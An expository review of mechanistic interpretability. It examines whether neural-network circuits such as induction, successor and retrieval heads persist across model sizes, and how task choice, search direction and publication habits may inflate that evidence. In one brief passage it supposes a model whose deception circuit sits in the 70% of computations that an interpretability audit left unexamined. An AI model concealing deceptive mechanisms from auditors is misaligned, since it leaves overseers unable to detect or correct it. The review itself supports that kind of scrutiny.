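# Selection and publication biases in the evidence for scale-stable neural network mechanisms

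## What it means for a mechanism to persist across model sizes

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Engineers design the training procedure, but training itself sets the millions or billions of numerical parameters that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down the resulting method. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the work as reverse engineering in three steps: take the network apart into components, form hypotheses about what each one does, and test them, revising the components or the hypotheses when a test fails.

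Much interpretability research uses small networks, although the practical concerns are mostly about large ones. Papers often report finding the same mechanism, meaning the internal computation that produces a given behaviour, in a small model and then in larger ones. How far such reports overstate the continuity depends on which mechanisms researchers pick, how they search for them, what they accept as a match and what they publish. Few studies have measured any of this directly.

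### Transformers, attention heads and circuits

Most of these language models are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one position to another, and then multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

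Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, write out the arithmetic. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the state of the model after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 stands for the input vectors and Attn_k and MLP_k for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k contribute. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because every component adds to the sum and none overwrites it, a researcher can take out one head's contribution, or put another in its place, and see what the later layers make of the altered sum. Most of the experiments in this literature rest on that property.

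A circuit is the small set of components and connections said to carry out a mechanism. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's full computational graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. The mechanism is what the network does, and the circuit is a researcher's description of where and how the network does it. This distinction matters when models differ in size, because one mechanism could in principle occupy three heads in one model and thirty in another. Heads are also an awkward unit because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a single attention head, like a single neuron, often has several unrelated roles.

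### Two running examples

The best-known component researchers have found in transformers is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. An attention head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Sally" holds a record of "Aunt". The induction head, in a later layer, matches the new "Aunt" to that record, retrieves "Sally" and raises its score as the next token.

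Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that earlier studies found induction heads in models of various sizes, usually at similar relative depths. He explains that following repeated token sequences directly helps predict the next token, which is what language models are trained to do, so it would be odd if models of different sizes did not all learn to do it. Induction heads are therefore close to a best case for persistence, and it is risky to generalise from them to other mechanisms.

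The second example is the indirect-object task. Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". This takes more than copying, because the model has to distinguish the name that appears twice from the name that appears once, and choose the latter. The task suits experiments because it has a one-word answer, and the difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" measures how strongly it prefers the right name. Researchers mapped a circuit for the task in GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

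### Ablation, activation patching and faithfulness

To claim that a head belongs to a circuit, a researcher has to show that the head affects the model's behaviour. Ablation tests this by disabling a component, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and checking whether the behaviour changes. If the model stops preferring "Mary" when a head is ablated, that head probably contributed to the preference.

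Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect. Here, they are the sentence above and a version in which Mary gives the drink, which makes "John" the right answer. The researcher then copies one head's output from the first run into the second and lets the rest of the second run continue. If this shifts the model's output back towards "Mary", that head carries information about which name to give. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers store, alter and replace internal values in this way with little computing infrastructure. They give the GPT-2 family as an example of the models it lets researchers inspect.

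Both methods test components. Faithfulness tests the whole circuit: it is how much of the model's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is disrupted. A common way to put a number on it is

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m is the measure of behaviour, such as the score gap between "Mary" and "John", taken with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, and with the full model intact. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gap is 4.0 in the full model, 3.4 with only the circuit working and 0 with everything disrupted. The circuit's faithfulness is then 85%.

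A high figure still leaves room for error. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit sufficient for the behaviour on the test examples may omit redundant pathways or fail on unusual inputs. Measuring a component's causal effect also reveals little about what it computes. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies locate the components that matter for a behaviour without specifying what operation they perform. Two such studies, one on a small model and one on a large one, could each find a handful of important heads without showing that the two models solve the task in the same way.

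### Why researchers want mechanisms to persist

The most obvious reason to care whether mechanisms persist across model sizes is that large models take much more compute to study. Trott ran his own analysis, on models of between 14 and 410 million parameters, on a 2022 Mac laptop. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into more readable pieces, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model of 9 billion parameters. They consider this intractable at present for frontier models. If mechanisms persist, we can learn something about frontier models from work on small ones. Vilas and colleagues observe that most researchers assume "without guarantees" that their strategies will scale in this way.

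The assumption is known as universality. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* as the last of three claims about neural networks. It holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A feature, in their sense, is a direction in a layer's activity that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve in an image. They presented all three claims as speculative, and said they saw value in stating a strong version of an idea that might turn out false.

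Olah and colleagues' evidence came from image recognition. Detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, appeared in several architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and residual networks, and also in models trained on a different set of photographs. They called this evidence "anecdotal". They suspected that universality was probably true, but left open whether it held only for a few low-level visual features. They would have liked to characterise several features, show that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlation is not enough because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same pictures even though they detect different things.

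That comparison covered different architectures and training sets. Persistence across sizes is a narrower claim, usually about one family of models that differ in size but share an architecture and a training recipe. It might be easier to satisfy, though a larger network has room for methods that a smaller one cannot fit.

Researchers disagree about how much depends on universality. Sawant and Krejčí write that without it, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure", since every network could have its own procedures. Olah and colleagues were less pessimistic. They thought that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.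 This less pessimistic view seems right. Without universality, the work would take much more effort and each result would go out of date sooner, but a circuit in one important model would still be worth knowing.

By 2026 the claim had two versions. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the internal representations also converge. They find that attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models and scales support the weak form. The strong form has less support, and they cite recent studies that found the usual similarity measurements fragile. Reports that a mechanism persists mostly concern the weak form, so selection could distort the evidence for that form in particular.

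### Which models interpretability studies today

Barez and colleagues say that researchers have developed and tested the field's methods predominantly on transformer language models that generate text one token at a time, and that fine-grained methods such as circuit discovery can require impractical amounts of computing on frontier models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, uses four models chosen for their prominence in the field and their range of sizes, families and capabilities: Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion, Qwen-2.5 with half a billion, and GPT-2 Small. The largest has about seventy times as many parameters as the smallest. *MIB* says that researchers have studied GPT-2 Small extensively, and that it may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

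*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task, seven years after the model's release. Reusing them is reasonable because results accumulate and a new method is easier to check where the answer is partly known. But it also means that much of what the field knows about circuits concerns one model and a few tasks. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) criticises most current work for building interpretations ad hoc for a fixed task and a fixed model, which makes the results hard to generalise.

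### Persistence rate and coverage rate

"Mechanisms persist across scale" can refer to two different rates. The persistence rate is the share of a small model's mechanisms that are also present in a larger model. The coverage rate is the share of the larger model's mechanisms that are also present in the small one. Both rates have the same numerator, the number of mechanisms the two models share, but different denominators.

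Take an invented case. A small model has 10 mechanisms, a large one has 40, and they share 8.

| Quantity (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence rate | 8 shared ÷ 10 in the small model | 80% |
| Coverage rate | 8 shared ÷ 40 in the large model | 20% |

Of the large model's 40 mechanisms, 32 have no counterpart in the small one, so someone who hears only the first figure will wrongly conclude that the large model is mostly familiar. The coverage rate equals the persistence rate multiplied by the ratio of the small model's mechanism count to the large model's, here 10/40. Even if all ten small-model mechanisms survived, coverage could not exceed 25%. It seems likely that large models have many more mechanisms than small ones, though nobody has shown this by counting. If they do, high persistence will routinely occur alongside low coverage.

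A researcher who has mapped a circuit in a small model can use the persistence rate to judge whether it is worth looking for in a large one. The coverage rate bears on whether small models can stand in for large ones in safety work, where the danger lies in what nobody has examined. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no circuit for deception, when the circuit is in the other 70%. When coverage is low, findings from a small model can miss a dangerous circuit in the same way, even if every one of them holds in the large model.

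Neither rate is easy to measure, because both require a complete list of the mechanisms in at least one model, and no such list exists for any language model. Making one is difficult even for much simpler networks. Barez and colleagues describe a dispute over the algorithm that networks learn for a type of abstract algebra. One group of researchers explained the algorithm, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete. The number of mechanisms a researcher counts depends on which of these explanations they accept.

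### Four filters between the mechanisms and the published record

What readers can see is a set of papers. Four filters stand between the mechanisms that exist in models and the ones that reach print:

1. Choice of task and model: researchers start with behaviours that have short, clean answers and with models that are cheap and well supplied with tools, and the mechanisms they find there may recur more often than the average mechanism does.
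2. Direction of search: having found a mechanism in a small model, researchers look for that mechanism in the large one, which gives them little chance of meeting anything that only the large model has.
3. Criterion of sameness: somebody has to decide how much two circuits must have in common to count as one mechanism, and a loose standard turns partial resemblance into persistence.
4. Decision to publish: a null transfer, meaning an attempt to find a known mechanism in another model that does not find it, is harder to write up as a result and may never appear.

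The literature as a whole can mislead without any misconduct, even if each researcher chooses a tractable task, looks where earlier work suggests, applies a reasonable standard and writes up what worked. Trott compares the problem to cognitive science's heavy reliance on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, which also produced a misleading literature.

The invented models above show how the distortion could build up. Suppose researchers study six of the small model's ten mechanisms and, because the tasks are simple, five of those six are among the eight that persist. They look for all six in the large model, find five, and publish only those five. The literature then shows five successes in five attempts, although the true persistence rate is 80%. The coverage rate of 20% does not appear in the literature because nobody checked whether the small model had the large model's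 other 32 mechanisms.

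## What studies of stable mechanisms tested and found

Few researchers have extracted circuits from a whole series of models and compared them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained on one dataset at many sizes. EleutherAI also saved 154 snapshots of each model as it trained on 300 billion tokens, so Tigges and colleagues could look for continuity during training as well as across sizes. Most of their evidence is about training rather than size.

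### Extracting circuits from Pythia

They took four tasks from earlier interpretability papers:

- Indirect object: in the John-and-Mary sentence, the model should prefer "Mary".
- Gendered pronoun: after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", it should prefer "he" to "she".
- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should prefer two digits above 32.
- Subject-verb agreement: after "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

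They picked these tasks because even the smaller models could do them, and because earlier work on other models gave clues to how Pythia might do them. They used 70 example sentences each for the indirect-object and pronoun tasks, and 200 each for the other two.

To find a circuit, Tigges and colleagues scored every connection between components with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It estimates how much the model's performance would suffer if that connection carried activity from a corrupted sentence, such as the one in which Mary gives the drink. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the full model's performance, initially allowing at most 5% of all connections. Patching connections one at a time is more accurate, but it needs more runs as the model grows. Even with the faster method, the circuit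 search took too much computation to include the models of 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, so the study reports only task performance curves for those two. The circuits come from models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, a 40-fold range.

### What recurred as the models grew

By the end of training, every model except the smallest performed about equally well on the tasks, which is expected because the tasks were chosen to be easy. Models of different sizes also learned each task after training on similar amounts of text, and their specialised heads formed at similar points in training. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence (Friday after Thursday), formed at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence in the indirect-object task, formed between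 2 and 8 billion tokens. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared, formed in the same period but at varying speeds.

Larger models did not always learn faster. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest had learning curves more like that of the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the speed at which the specialised heads form may limit how fast a model learns the task. That is plausible, but they extracted no circuits from the two largest models, where the slowdown is most surprising.

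Individual heads were much less stable than the schedule. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head lost its function just as a head in a later layer acquired it. Task performance held steady throughout, so the model evidently compensates when a head changes function.

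Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of components in its circuit, averaged over training, was 0.72 for the indirect-object and agreement tasks, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. Each correlation is based on at most six model sizes. With six, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the one for greater-than does. The correlation is positive in all four tasks, which is some evidence that circuits grow with model size, but the strength of the relationship is very uncertain.

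### One algorithm tested across sizes

The result most relevant to persistence is that models of different sizes seem to run the same algorithm. Tigges and colleagues tested this step by step for the indirect-object task only, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out the 70-million model because it does not learn the task. They worked out the circuit in the fully trained 160-million model, following the method that earlier researchers had used on GPT-2 Small, and turned each step of it into a test. Working backwards from the answer, the steps are:

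1. Name-mover heads raise the score of "Mary", and copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John", the name that occurs twice.
2. S-inhibition heads send the name-movers a signal that steers them away from "John", the subject of the sentence.
3. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current word, supply the S-inhibition heads with the information that "John" has occurred before.

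The score for each step is a ratio:

score = effect of ablating the named types of head ÷ effect of ablating all heads that could act at that step.

The researchers measured these effects with path patching, a form of activation patching that sends the change in a head's output along one chosen route to isolate a single link in the circuit. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. They stayed fairly level through training once the circuit had formed.

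This is good evidence that models across a roughly eighteenfold range of sizes use the same algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the larger models use no other method, because the scores count only the types of head that the researchers had already named. A score of 50% leaves half of the effect at that step unexplained, and a method used only by the larger model would fall in that half.

Tigges and colleagues do report one difference. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while other models' circuits do. The last test pools duplicate-token heads with induction heads, so a model can score well with either kind, and the difference may not affect its score. The researchers could notice it because duplicate-token heads were already known from GPT-2 Small, and an unfamiliar type of head would have been harder to spot.

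The tests also differ in strictness. To count as a name-mover, a head had to pass a 10% threshold on a separate test of copying. At the earliest step, a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, which the researchers then confirmed by looking at its attention patterns. They don't report how much of the effect the same number of randomly chosen heads would explain, so it is hard to know how impressive 50% is at that step.

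The same type of attention head can have different effects in different models. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance on this task in GPT-2 Small, where they lowered the score of the correct name, but helped in Pythia, where they lowered the score of the wrong name. A list of head types would not show this difference, because both circuits include copy-suppression heads.

Tigges and colleagues did not run a comparable test across sizes for the other three tasks. They briefly checked that the greater-than circuits resembled those in earlier work. They also checked that MLPs still did most of the computation in the pronoun and agreement tasks. The evidence that algorithms persist across sizes therefore comes from one task in one model family.

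*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* acknowledges most of these limitations. It says that its tasks are a narrow range that small models can manage, and that it is "very possible" that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, would show different trends. It adds that the study cannot show whether the results hold outside Pythia, whose models share an architecture and a training setup. The abstract says that algorithms "tend to replicate" across scale, while EleutherAI's web page for the paper says that they "can replicate", a weaker claim that better fits a single task. Later citations can omit the qualifications. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites the study, among others, for the statement that similar circuits recur consistently across models and scales.

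### Induction heads, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

The evidence for induction heads is older and covers a wider range of model sizes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had already found these heads in two-layer models without MLPs, and in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) they set out to show that the heads matter in large models too. They studied 34 transformers, each trained once, including a series of six ordinary language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

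"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence, and copy it. By this definition, induction heads formed in every model studied that had more than one layer. They formed in one-layer models only when the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough.

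Induction heads appeared in a narrow window of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues measured as how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference grew from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) and was nearly the same across model sizes.

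The researchers directly observed induction heads in large models, but they inferred that these heads account for most of the in-context learning there. They ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, but none on the full-scale series. They called the evidence for large models correlational and labelled the step from small models to large ones "analogy". The rival explanation that worried them most was that larger models have more heads, so other mechanisms that small models have no room for could form in the same training window and account for much of the in-context learning.

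Their data contain a hint of such novelty. In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attend to the right place but lower the score of the token there, and they listed these under unexplained curiosities. The behavioural definition can also hide differences. In GPT-2, they saw signs of induction heads that would pass the same test but work differently, by finding the position of the earlier copy and moving one place along.

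*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reported the kind of ablations that the 2022 study lacked. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had shown that some of the influential heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, do not behave like induction heads on random repeated tokens. Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task followed by a new case, disabled between 1% and 20% of its heads, and compared the drop in performance with the drop caused by disabling randomly chosen heads.

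In all 12 models, removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads, and the gap widened with model size. Because the two kinds of head are correlated, the researchers repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

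This does not refute the 2022 result on its own measure. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above 345 million parameters, induction heads still affect the fall in error between the 50th and 500th tokens more than function-vector heads do, though the difference shrinks with scale. But the same name had also been used for learning a task from examples, and for that, induction heads looked central in small models but turned out to be marginal in larger ones, even though they were still present. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong versions of universality.

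### Successor heads and retrieval heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, first found successor heads in GPT-2 Small and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They then searched more widely and reported them in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. They tested each head directly from its weights, checking, for example, whether "Monday" as input made the head raise "Tuesday" above every other day. They counted a head as a successor head if it gave the right answer for more than half of the tokens in a set of numerals, number words, ordinals, days, months and letters. The numerals from 1 to 200 make up roughly two-thirds of that set, before counting spelling variants, so a head could pass on numerals alone.

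Gould and colleagues plotted the best score for every model they tested, including those without a successor head. An appendix describes GPT-2 Large as a randomly selected model without one, which implies that there were others. The abstract gives the range of model sizes but doesn't mention the failures, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily think that every model in that range has a successor head.

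They also studied how successor heads work in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and found features that tokens share when their positions in a sequence end in the same digit, such as "2", "32" and "172". They conclude that successor heads use similar features "in all cases". The appendix on universality shows the corresponding plots for two other models, a larger Pythia and a version of GPT-2 Medium. The evidence that the heads exist therefore covers many more models than the evidence about how they work.

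Tigges and colleagues later rebuilt the successor score because the original code was not public. They found that the heads' successor behaviour weakens later in Pythia's training, even though performance on the greater-than task does not decline.

The boldest claim is about retrieval heads, which copy a needed piece of information from far back in a long text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) calls them universal, meaning that any model that can handle long texts has a small set of them. The tested models include versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5-14B and Mixtral-8x7B. These models span a narrow range of sizes and are not all independent. Some are chat or long-context versions of others, and Mixtral's developers presumably built it from Mistral-7B.

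In the test, researchers hide a sentence in a long irrelevant text and measure what fraction of its tokens each head copies into the answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) objects that this rewards only literal copying and may miss heads that retrieve by meaning. Every model also has some highest-scoring heads, so disabling those heads and measuring the effect gives more informative evidence. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), which studies newer Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, recounts the original finding that masking these heads sharply reduces factual accuracy on long texts, while masking others does not. *DySCO* (2026), a paper on improving long-text performance, repeats the word "universal" in its background section, which adds a citation to the claim but doesn't test it.

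### Six claims side by side

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the most recent study in the comparison, again uses Pythia models. It reports results for all 75 circuits in its main experiment, which covered five models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, five bands of token frequency and three samples per band. The circuit's share of the model's connections fell from about 30% in the smallest model to about 3% in the largest. This is compatible with Tigges and colleagues' finding that larger models have larger circuits, because larger models also have many more connections in total.

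In the largest model, the circuits kept 83–94% of the full model's accuracy, about as much as in the smallest. But the divergence between the circuits' and the full model's predictions over all possible tokens roughly doubled, from 0.23–0.27 in the smallest model to 0.51–0.65 in the largest, so the circuits explain the largest model's whole output less well.

| Study | Mechanism and starting point | Sizes tested | Criterion | Attempts and failures across models |
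|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Induction heads, known from two-layer models | 34 models; main series 13M–13B | Attention and copying on repeated random tokens | Given; ordinary one-layer models fail |
| Gould and colleagues | Successor heads, first seen in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B | 31M–12B | Correct successor for over half of a token set | Every model plotted; failures visible in the plot |
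| *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* | Retrieval heads, from a hidden-sentence test | Mostly 7B–14B, plus Mixtral-8x7B | Share of hidden tokens the head copies | Models listed; claimed for all with long-context ability |
| Tigges and colleagues | Indirect-object algorithm, known from GPT-2 Small | 160M–2.8B | Share of effect from known head types at three steps | Given, with reasons for omitted sizes |
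| Yin and Steinhardt | Function-vector heads, known from earlier work | 12 models, 70M–7B | Harm from ablation, against random heads | Given for all 12 |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Circuits for one task at five token frequencies | Five models, 70M–1.4B | Accuracy the circuit retains | Given for all 75 circuits |

The table is a selection of prominent and recent claims, not a systematic review, so its proportions are weak evidence about the literature as a whole. All six studies identify the models they tried, which is better than one might expect of a literature suspected of selective reporting, and lets readers count how many models were tested.

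None of the six studies provides the total number of mechanisms needed to calculate what fraction persist as models grow, because each began with a mechanism or task that someone had already chosen. Olsson and colleagues' results from 34 models show how often induction heads form, but not how often an arbitrary mechanism survives an increase in size.

The number of models reported to share a mechanism depends on which models a study includes. The retrieval-head claim covers only models that can already handle long texts, and Tigges and colleagues dropped the one model that could not do the indirect-object task. These exclusions are sensible, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism of an ability that a model lacks, but they weaken the claim from "this mechanism appears at every size" to "this mechanism appears wherever the model has the ability".

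Other findings since 2025 have been mixed. Trott found regularities in previous-token heads across Pythia models. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that attention-layer design matters more to circuits than parameter count does. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports that models of about a billion parameters with different architectures form different circuits for the same composed tasks. The limits that Tigges and colleagues stated in 2024 still apply to much of this research. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) stops at 4 billion parameters, includes no multi-step tasks, and leaves open whether its results would hold in larger models.

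A single task may also involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) constructs 32 variants of four standard tasks, including seven of the indirect-object task, and tests whether a circuit found on one variant explains the model's behaviour on another. This held in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs (32%). The study compares wordings of a task rather than sizes of model, but unlike the six studies in the table, it lays out a set of candidate matches in advance and counts the failures.

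## Choosing simple tasks and convenient model families

Researchers comparing models of different sizes need a task that the smallest model can do, which is partly why Tigges and colleagues chose easy tasks. The sample therefore excludes mechanisms for harder tasks.

Sharkey and colleagues call the reliance on easy tasks "streetlight interpretability", presumably after the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys where the light is better. They write that researchers have deliberately selected tasks that are simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find the circuit for an arbitrary task. Attempts on less convenient tasks have been less successful. They also point out that a person decides which sentences make up a task, and the model may not process those sentences in the same way. A circuit can match the model's average performance on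 a task and still poorly reflect its behavior on individual examples.

These choices distort the persistence rate and the coverage rate in different ways. If the small model cannot do a task, it probably lacks the mechanism for it. That mechanism lowers the coverage rate but doesn't affect the persistence rate, which includes only mechanisms found in the small model. The persistence rate is distorted when researchers study only the tidiest tasks the small model can do.

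### How easy tasks could inflate the persistence rate

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of a small model's mechanisms are simple and 60% are complex. Simple mechanisms persist in the larger model 90% of the time and complex ones 40% of the time. The true persistence rate is

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%.

Now suppose that 90% of the mechanisms researchers study are simple. Even if they make no mistakes, they will find

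0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%.

The error is the product of two gaps:

error = (simple share of the sample − simple share of the model) × (persistence of simple mechanisms − persistence of complex ones).

Here that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points. More studies of the same kind would not reduce it, but would only make the 85% figure more precise.

The sample is also nearly blind to the complex mechanisms. The next table keeps everything else fixed and varies how often they persist.

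| Persistence of complex mechanisms (invented) | True persistence rate | Rate found in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 82% |
| 40% | 60% | 85% |
| 70% | 78% | 88% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

Across the four cases, the true rate varies by 48 points and the rate in the sample by 8. Researchers who chose tasks this way would report high persistence in all four cases, so a high reported rate would be weak evidence about which case applies.

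### A task that only the largest model could do

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, an in-house Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The smaller models they tested lacked this ability. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting, each with four options labelled A to D.

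When the models had to give the letter, the versions of Chinchilla with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about chance, while the 70-billion version scored 68%. When the researchers scored the models on the text of the answer instead, the 7-billion version rose to 32%, so it had learned some of the material but could not turn it into a letter. A second test required no such knowledge. The models had to find a given word fragment among four options, and again only the largest beat chance. The smaller ones favoured A, B, C and D over other outputs, but spread the probability evenly among the four.

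The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. Copying their outputs from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance. The 45 include "correct-letter heads", which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and copy it. Other heads, called content gatherers, pass them information from the text of that option.

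The heads the researchers found in the 70-billion-parameter model attended to the option labels. They remark that one might have expected something closer to an induction head. With that mechanism, the model would attach each letter to the text of its option, then find the right text and read off the letter. Anyone who had searched the model for this familiar design would have started from a wrong guess.

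Lieberum and colleagues left much of the mechanism unexplained. They could compress the signals that steer the correct-letter heads into three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions, and they guessed that these dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list". But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the model did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They also mapped little of the circuit that feeds the heads.

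Although the Chinchilla study aimed to go beyond small-model tasks, the researchers used six MMLU topics on which the model did particularly well, expecting the circuit to be easier to find there. They also simplified the problem by setting aside the question of how the model retrieves the relevant facts.

Lieberum and colleagues think that the ability appeared only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, and probably not because the task is inherently hard for a neural network. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more of these questions might well have learned to answer them, so the result does not prove that large models can contain mechanisms that small models cannot. Still, a comparison limited to tasks that Chinchilla 7B could do would have missed a working mechanism in Chinchilla 70B.

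Lieberum and colleagues left open whether other models use the same or a similar algorithm. Three years later, Venkatesh cited their study as mixed evidence on whether circuit analysis scales, because the techniques transferred to the large model but researchers only partly understood what the components meant. He objected that earlier work on scale, including this study, had not treated architecture as a separate variable. His own comparison went back to tasks that small models can do.

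### Whether simple mechanisms are stable

The calculation above assumed that simple mechanisms persist more often than complex ones. Research on very simple tasks gives some reason to doubt this assumption, although it sounds plausible.

One such task is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. Earlier researchers had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, as a person does when reading a clock. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks do this and others do something else:

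- Clock: add the angles of the two numbers and read off the number at the resulting angle.
- Pizza: take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum from the slice in which the midpoint falls.

For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

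Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k sets the order of the numbers around the circle. Both give the correct answer the highest score. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero when a and b lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and the slices are hard to tell apart. One Pizza network answered only 32.8% of sums correctly when the researchers left it a single circle. With all six of the circles it had learned, it got every sum right.

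In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the algorithm a network learned depended partly on its size. They varied a setting that ran from no useful attention to normal attention. Networks with a high setting tended to learn Clock, and those with a low setting tended to learn Pizza. The switching point rose as networks grew wider, so widening a network at a fixed setting could change its algorithm from Clock to Pizza. Deeper networks were less likely to arrange the numbers in clean circles, which appeared in 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers mostly left for later study. All these networks scored 100% on sums they had not seen in training, so these differences could not be detected from their answers.

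The result shows that an easily defined task can have several good solutions, and that a network's size can affect which one it learns. It doesn't show that language models change algorithms as they grow, because these networks are tiny and trained only on addition, and an ordinary transformer uses attention at full strength.

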